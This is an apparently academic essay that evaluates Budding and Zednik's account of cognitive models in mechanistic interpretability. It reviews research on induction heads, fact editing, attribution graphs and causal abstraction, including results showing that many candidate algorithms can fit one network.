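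A replication published with the paper tested the algorithm more directly. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that his group had replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. For the earlier head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head. For the induction head, a simple rule based on exact matches recovered about 65%, and a rule that also matched longer sequences added another 10 points. The textbook description therefore leaves out about a third of what the induction head contributes.

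### Copying and learning from examples

Researchers use "in-context learning" in two senses. Olsson and colleagues used it to mean that a model's predictions improve as a text gets longer. More often it refers to few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Budding and Zednik describe it as the ability "to learn from examples", which fits few-shot learning better, but the knock-out experiments they discuss measured how much predictions improve as a text gets longer.

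In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested few-shot learning in two much larger models, including Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model saw four-letter strings labelled "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, as in XHXH, and "Bar" if they did not. It then had to label a new string. With ten examples, Llama was right 91.3% of the time. Crosbie and Shutova then disabled the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores, about ten heads, by replacing their outputs with averages. Accuracy fell to 59.7%, compared with 85.9% when they disabled random heads in the same layers. When they disabled 3% of heads, accuracy fell to 51.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 79.7% for random heads.

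They also left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier. This reduced accuracy to 65.3% when applied to the top 1% of heads and 58.7% when applied to the top 3%, so most of the accuracy lost by removing the heads came from losing that pattern of attention. This causal evidence came from a fairly large model and was published in the same month as Budding and Zednik's paper.

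In these tasks, however, the right label always appears in the prompt. A head that only copies tokens can't supply an answer that is missing from the prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) gives the example "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", which the model should continue with "Cairo".

Another kind of head, the function vector head, may be more important for such tasks. To find these heads, researchers record a head's average output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. They then give the model a prompt with the answers shuffled, so that Greece is paired with Beijing, and insert the recorded average. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task itself.

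Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top-scoring 2% of heads of each kind had no members in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5% to 15%. But heads that scored highly on one measure tended to score fairly highly on the other, so an experiment that disabled induction heads could easily disable some function vector heads too.

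Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. When they used the measure based on loss, however, induction heads mattered more in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as the models grew.

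This probably explains part of Crosbie and Shutova's result, since they did not separate the two kinds of head. It may not explain all of it. Their letter tasks reward copying a label, whereas Yin and Steinhardt averaged over a broader set. (The comparison of tasks is an inference from the two designs.)

Induction heads may still matter as a stage in training. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no function vector heads turned into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one.

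*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) also suggests that no single head performs in-context copying alone. It describes tests on eight small open models in which researchers disabled only the top induction head. Copying got significantly worse in three of the models, but the effect was weak or statistically insignificant in the GPT-2 family. Disabling the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

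This weakens Budding and Zednik's example more than their method. Functional analysts expect to revise how they divide up a capacity, and here experiments inside the networks showed that "in-context learning" covered at least two capacities. But an engineer who relied on the original analysis to stop a large model from learning tasks from its prompts would have disabled the wrong heads.

### Finding a part and changing it

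Budding and Zednik themselves worry that a behaviour may depend on many layers, which would make it hard to assign to a particular structure. They also worry that even where researchers have found a structure, changing it may disrupt other things the model does.

Budding discusses both in her work on tacit knowledge, using a 2022 experiment on factual recall by Kevin Meng and colleagues. Meng's team gave a language model prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", which it completes with "Paris". They corrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. This procedure, called causal tracing, pointed to MLPs in the middle layers.

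They then edited the weights of one of these MLPs so that the model associated the Eiffel Tower with Rome. To judge an edit, they checked whether the model also gave the new answer to paraphrases of the prompt, and whether its answers about unrelated subjects stayed the same. Both scores were high but below 100%. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that a shared internal structure handles different phrasings of a fact. She adds that a single unit is often involved in several processes, so an edit may change unrelated predictions or erase earlier associations.

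The edits worked, but in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments and found that edits in other places worked about as well, and that the causal tracing results did not predict which layer would be best to edit. Budding suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers, or that layers may duplicate one another's function, in which case causal tracing would find only part of the structure.

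A successful edit to a layer does not show that the layer had stored the fact. Suppose, as an invented example, that a middle layer adds 4 points to the score for "Paris" and that no other layer affects the answer. Causal tracing would correctly identify that layer. But an engineer could edit a later layer to add 6 points to "Rome", and the model would answer "Rome" even though the middle layer still added 4 points to "Paris".

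This is a problem for the claim that a dually constrained model supports intervention. A researcher can correctly identify which part of a network normally produces an answer and still not know where best to edit the network. An engineer can also find an effective edit by trial and error without knowing how the network produces the answer. Knowledge of a network's internals may help with both prediction and control, but knowledge that helps with one does not automatically help with the other.

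### The problem of scale

Budding and Zednik leave open whether mechanistic interpretability will work for large models. Elhage and colleagues had already identified one reason for doubt. Their methods had made little progress on MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Because many attention heads interact with MLPs, researchers could understand less than the remaining third of a model by studying attention alone.

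In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers applied a method that includes MLPs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released the year before. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows which units influenced which others on the way to the answer. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They checked this by replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

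That result comes close to what Budding and Zednik want, because the researchers could state an intermediate step and use it to change the answer predictably. But the researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Like a LIME explanation, each graph also covers just one input, although LIME doesn't identify anything inside the model to intervene on.

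Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should expect such limits. They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour scientists can't explain through a handful of parts. A large model's weights can fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress them into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend starting from larger patterns in a model's activity.

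Williams and colleagues respond in a footnote, and only to the charge that the field is "reductionist". They reply that explaining a system through its mechanisms doesn't make the lowest level the most important. This answers the charge fairly and leaves room for the kind of abstract model Budding and Zednik have in mind, but it doesn't answer the objection about compression. A higher-level description is shorter only because it omits detail, and researchers have to test whether it still predicts well enough for each model and behaviour.

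Designers can avoid this difficulty by deciding in advance where a capacity will be. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a component built to copy from earlier text. These models predicted the second half of repeated random sequences almost perfectly at every length tested, while ordinary models got worse as the distance between the copies grew. In tests with 128-token sequences, the new models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary ones. The designers knew where most of the copying happened because they had built the part that did it. However, copying is unusually easy to specify, and these models are small by current standards.

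## Causal abstraction as a test of a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction analysis starts with a complete algorithm and tests whether a trained network carries it out. Budding and Zednik count it as the second method that already produces cognitive models. They rely on work by Geiger, Lu and colleagues, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), who divide the procedure into three steps:

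1. Propose a simple causal model of the task, meaning a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others.
2. Assign each variable to a place in the network. The assignment is called an alignment map.
3. Swap internal values between two runs, and check that the network and the causal model still give the same output.

### Telling two ways of adding apart

Suppose a network correctly adds three digits, X, Y and Z. It might compute X + Y first and then add Z, or compute Y + Z first and then add X. We can't tell which from its outputs on ordinary inputs because both methods always give the same total.

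An interchange intervention can. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activity at the chosen place. The researcher then runs it on a base input, overwrites the activity at that place with the recorded activity, and lets the run continue. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source, the result depends on what the place holds:

- If it holds X + Y, the swap replaces 3 with 9, and the network outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
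- If it holds Y + Z, the swap replaces 5 with 12, and the network outputs 1 + 12 = 13.
- If it has no effect on the answer, the network still outputs 6.

Some source inputs can't distinguish the two hypotheses. Geiger and colleagues use (4, 5, 6) in their version of the example, and with that source both hypotheses predict 12. The predictions coincide whenever X and Z change by the same amount between the two inputs. The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs, and this happens in 6.7% of them.

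Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model agree:

accuracy = (swaps with matching outputs) / (all swaps tried)

Suppose a single number at some location equals X + Y. The score is 100% if the researcher assigns X + Y to it and 6.7% if the researcher assigns Y + Z.

The swap tests whether the network uses a value to produce its output, which the diagnostic classifiers for nested sums could not do. Geiger and colleagues describe an addition network with three internal units, which hold X + Y, Z and the full total. Only the unit with the total is connected to the output. A classifier could read X + Y perfectly from the first unit, but swapping that unit's value would not change the output.

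### A borrowed algorithm for comparing sentences

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In their artificial dataset, for example, "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" are labelled as a contradiction. Their proposed algorithm was the program that produced these labels. It works through a tree, comparing matching words, then combining the results into relations between phrases, and finally into the relation between the sentences.

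They compared two networks. One was built on BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, and labelled 88.5% of the test pairs correctly. The other was an LSTM, an older design, which they trained from scratch. It labelled 46.3% correctly.

They tested 13 variables from the tree, one at a time. For each variable, they tried dozens of places and at each one swapped activity between all pairs drawn from 1,000 examples. They reported the largest group of examples within which every swap gave matching outputs in both directions, rather than reporting the accuracy score. At least one swap in the group had to change the answer.

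The variable for the relation between the two object noun phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread", gave the best result. In the BERT network, it matched activity in the fourth layer on a group of 383 examples. The largest groups for the other 12 variables had between 55 and 214 examples. In the LSTM, no variable had a group of more than 25 examples.

Geiger and colleagues found parts of the algorithm, each on a minority of examples, and did not test the whole tree at once. Budding and Zednik describe the application simply as successful. A causal model that holds for 383 examples is also hard to use for prediction, because an engineer can't know in advance whether a new pair of sentences belongs to the group. And since only one swap had to change the answer, much of the agreement may come from cases where the algorithm predicted no change. Both objections are inferences from how the group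 was defined. Variables built from slightly different sets of words did no better, but one that also included the first sentence's subject noun held for 372 examples, so the evidence for the exact variable is weak.

In response to the partial match, the later paper *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes training BERT to fully represent the relations between phrases, on the hypothesis that it would then solve the task perfectly.

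Budding and Zednik see tools-to-theories at work in causal abstraction because researchers can borrow an existing algorithm and look for traces of it in the network. They are unsure whether the method's developers deliberately follow cognitive science, but there is good evidence that the developers do, at least in part. Geiger and colleagues recommend adapting candidate models from linguistics and cognitive science, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a general statement of the theory, compares interpretability research to the study of the human mind.

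Budding and Zednik doubt that the method will scale. The ways of adding three numbers are easy to list, but a huge number of causal models might explain next-word prediction. They suggest that borrowed algorithms could narrow the choice, as they do in cognitive science. The experiment on sentence pairs only weakly supports this, because the researchers already had the program that labelled the data, and nobody has a comparable program for ordinary text.

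### Learning where a variable is stored

Even when researchers have a good algorithm, they have to find its variables in the network. A layer of 16 neurons contains 65,535 possible groups of neurons, and a variable may not correspond to any of them.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two neurons:

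h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). A causal model that stores the two inputs separately predicts that replacing the base's first input with the source's will give "true". But replacing the base's h₁ with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "false". The first input is spread over both neurons, and the combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ recovers it. Swapping that combination instead gives a sum of 1.88, so the output is "true", as predicted.

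Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. It rotates a layer's activity into new coordinates, makes the swaps there and rotates the result back. It then adjusts the rotation step by step, without changing the network itself, so that the network's outputs agree more often with the causal model's.

Geiger, Wu and their co-authors tested this on a task psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The network receives two pairs of objects and must output true if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first layer of a small network, a learned rotation scored 100%, compared with 73% for the best assignment to groups of neurons and about 50% for guessing.

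A second experiment shows why a perfect score needs further checks. A BERT network also scored 100% for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the researchers could split the activity that matched this variable into two parts, one for each word, with a score of up to 98%. At that point, the network had stored the two words but had not yet computed the relation between them.

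Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the search so that it also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which they told to say yes only if an amount fell within a given price range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms that solve the task perfectly:

| What the algorithm stores | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
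|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range as a whole | 72% | about 60% |

Suppose the range is $3 to $8, the base amount is $1 and the source amount is $5. Without the swap, Alpaca should reject $1. But if it stores whether the amount is above the lower limit as a separate value, swapping in the source's value should make it accept $1, since $1 is also below the upper limit.

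The first two algorithms both fit well. They are compatible because the second only adds a variable to the first. Wu and colleagues also learned a rotation with a range of $5.49 to $8.49. When they tested the same rotation on a range of $2.51 to $5.51, the score went from 94% to 95%. The match also held when they added irrelevant text before the question and when they changed "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False", with a score of 83% in both cases.

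Both 2023 papers came out before Budding and Zednik's, which cites neither. They partly address the doubt about scale, since the search worked on a model far larger than the earlier ones. But Wu and colleagues wrote the four candidate causal models by hand for a very simple task, and acknowledge that they could test only the models they thought of.

### When almost any algorithm fits

A rotation is a linear map, which means that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow any reversible map, they can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, under four further conditions:

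- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be fitted to the order of the network's layers.

The addition example shows roughly why this works, though it is a simplification and not part of the proof. A network might never compute X + Y but have a layer whose activity is different for every input. A complicated enough map can identify the input from that activity and describe it by three numbers, X + Y, X and Z. For the base (1, 2, 3), these are 3, 1 and 3. Replacing the first number with 9 from the source gives 9, 1 and 3, which describes the input (1, 8, 3). The map converts this back into the activity for (1, 8, 3), and the network outputs 12, as the hypothesis predicts. The map has done the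 addition that the researcher attributes to the network. Some swaps produce combinations that no input has. For those, the map needs another pattern of activity that gives the right output, and the third condition guarantees that one exists.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can learn such maps in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps did much worse in the later layers of a trained network, while nonlinear maps did almost perfectly in every layer. They then gave language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps scored 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

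Budding and Zednik's account already rules out the untrained models. An algorithm that always finds the right name doesn't reproduce the behaviour of a model that guesses, so it fails the constraint from above however well it scores on swaps. The theorem is a bigger problem for their account because it concerns networks that solve the task, where behaviour doesn't distinguish between the algorithms.

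The trouble also arises with simple maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) assigned variables directly to groups of neurons, in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check, for each input, whether it alone is true. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

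They repeated the experiment with other networks and logical tasks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number of matches, up to about four tasks.

These tasks have only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so few distinct swaps could rule out a rival algorithm. Researchers have far more ways to tell algorithms apart in a language model, and the drop with several tasks suggests that harder training may help. But they also have many more places to search, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale to show why.

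### Limits on the map and tests on new inputs

One reply is to permit only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues followed a 410-million-parameter model through training, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but the researchers say they can't justify that impression formally. There is also evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is independent reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

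Linear maps can also mislead, even in the addition example. Suppose that a layer only holds X, Y and Z as three numbers, which the next layer adds up. One rotation isolates X + Y and leaves X − Y and Z alone. Replacing X + Y with 9 in the base (1, 2, 3) then gives X = 4, Y = 5 and Z = 3, and the output is 12. Another rotation isolates Y + Z, and the same procedure gives 13. Both hypotheses score 100%, although the layer has computed neither sum, and a researcher who tested only one hypothesis would not notice the problem. (This follows from the arithmetic and is not a published result.)

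Another reply, with more encouraging evidence, is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to learn it. Wu and colleagues applied their search to an untrained copy of Alpaca's architecture and reached scores of up to 69%, about what one gets by always giving the most common answer. On the tests with new ranges, added text and different answer words, the score fell to 0%, whereas the match in Alpaca persisted. Similarly, Sutter and colleagues found that their nonlinear maps scored poorly on sentences with names that had not appeared in the data used to learn the map. They note that their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can use limited data to learn one that also works on new inputs.

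A high score on swaps is therefore weak evidence by itself that a causal model is constrained from below. How much the network's internals constrain the model depends on which maps the researcher permits, how varied the test inputs are and which rival algorithms the researcher has tried. Budding and Zednik mention only the alignment and the agreement under interventions. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states or to pass several kinds of test. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

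They also consider no longer requiring a unique explanation, and asking only that an explanation predict behaviour and help people change it. That would suit Budding and Zednik's aims, and it fits the view of Williams and colleagues that a network has no single correct breakdown. But Budding and Zednik criticise LIME because its "explanatory stories" may fit the behaviour without being true. Causal abstraction is open to the same criticism, since one tiny network had 159 perfect matches. It still has one advantage over LIME, which is that each match identifies something inside the network that an engineer can change, with a known effect on the inputs tested.
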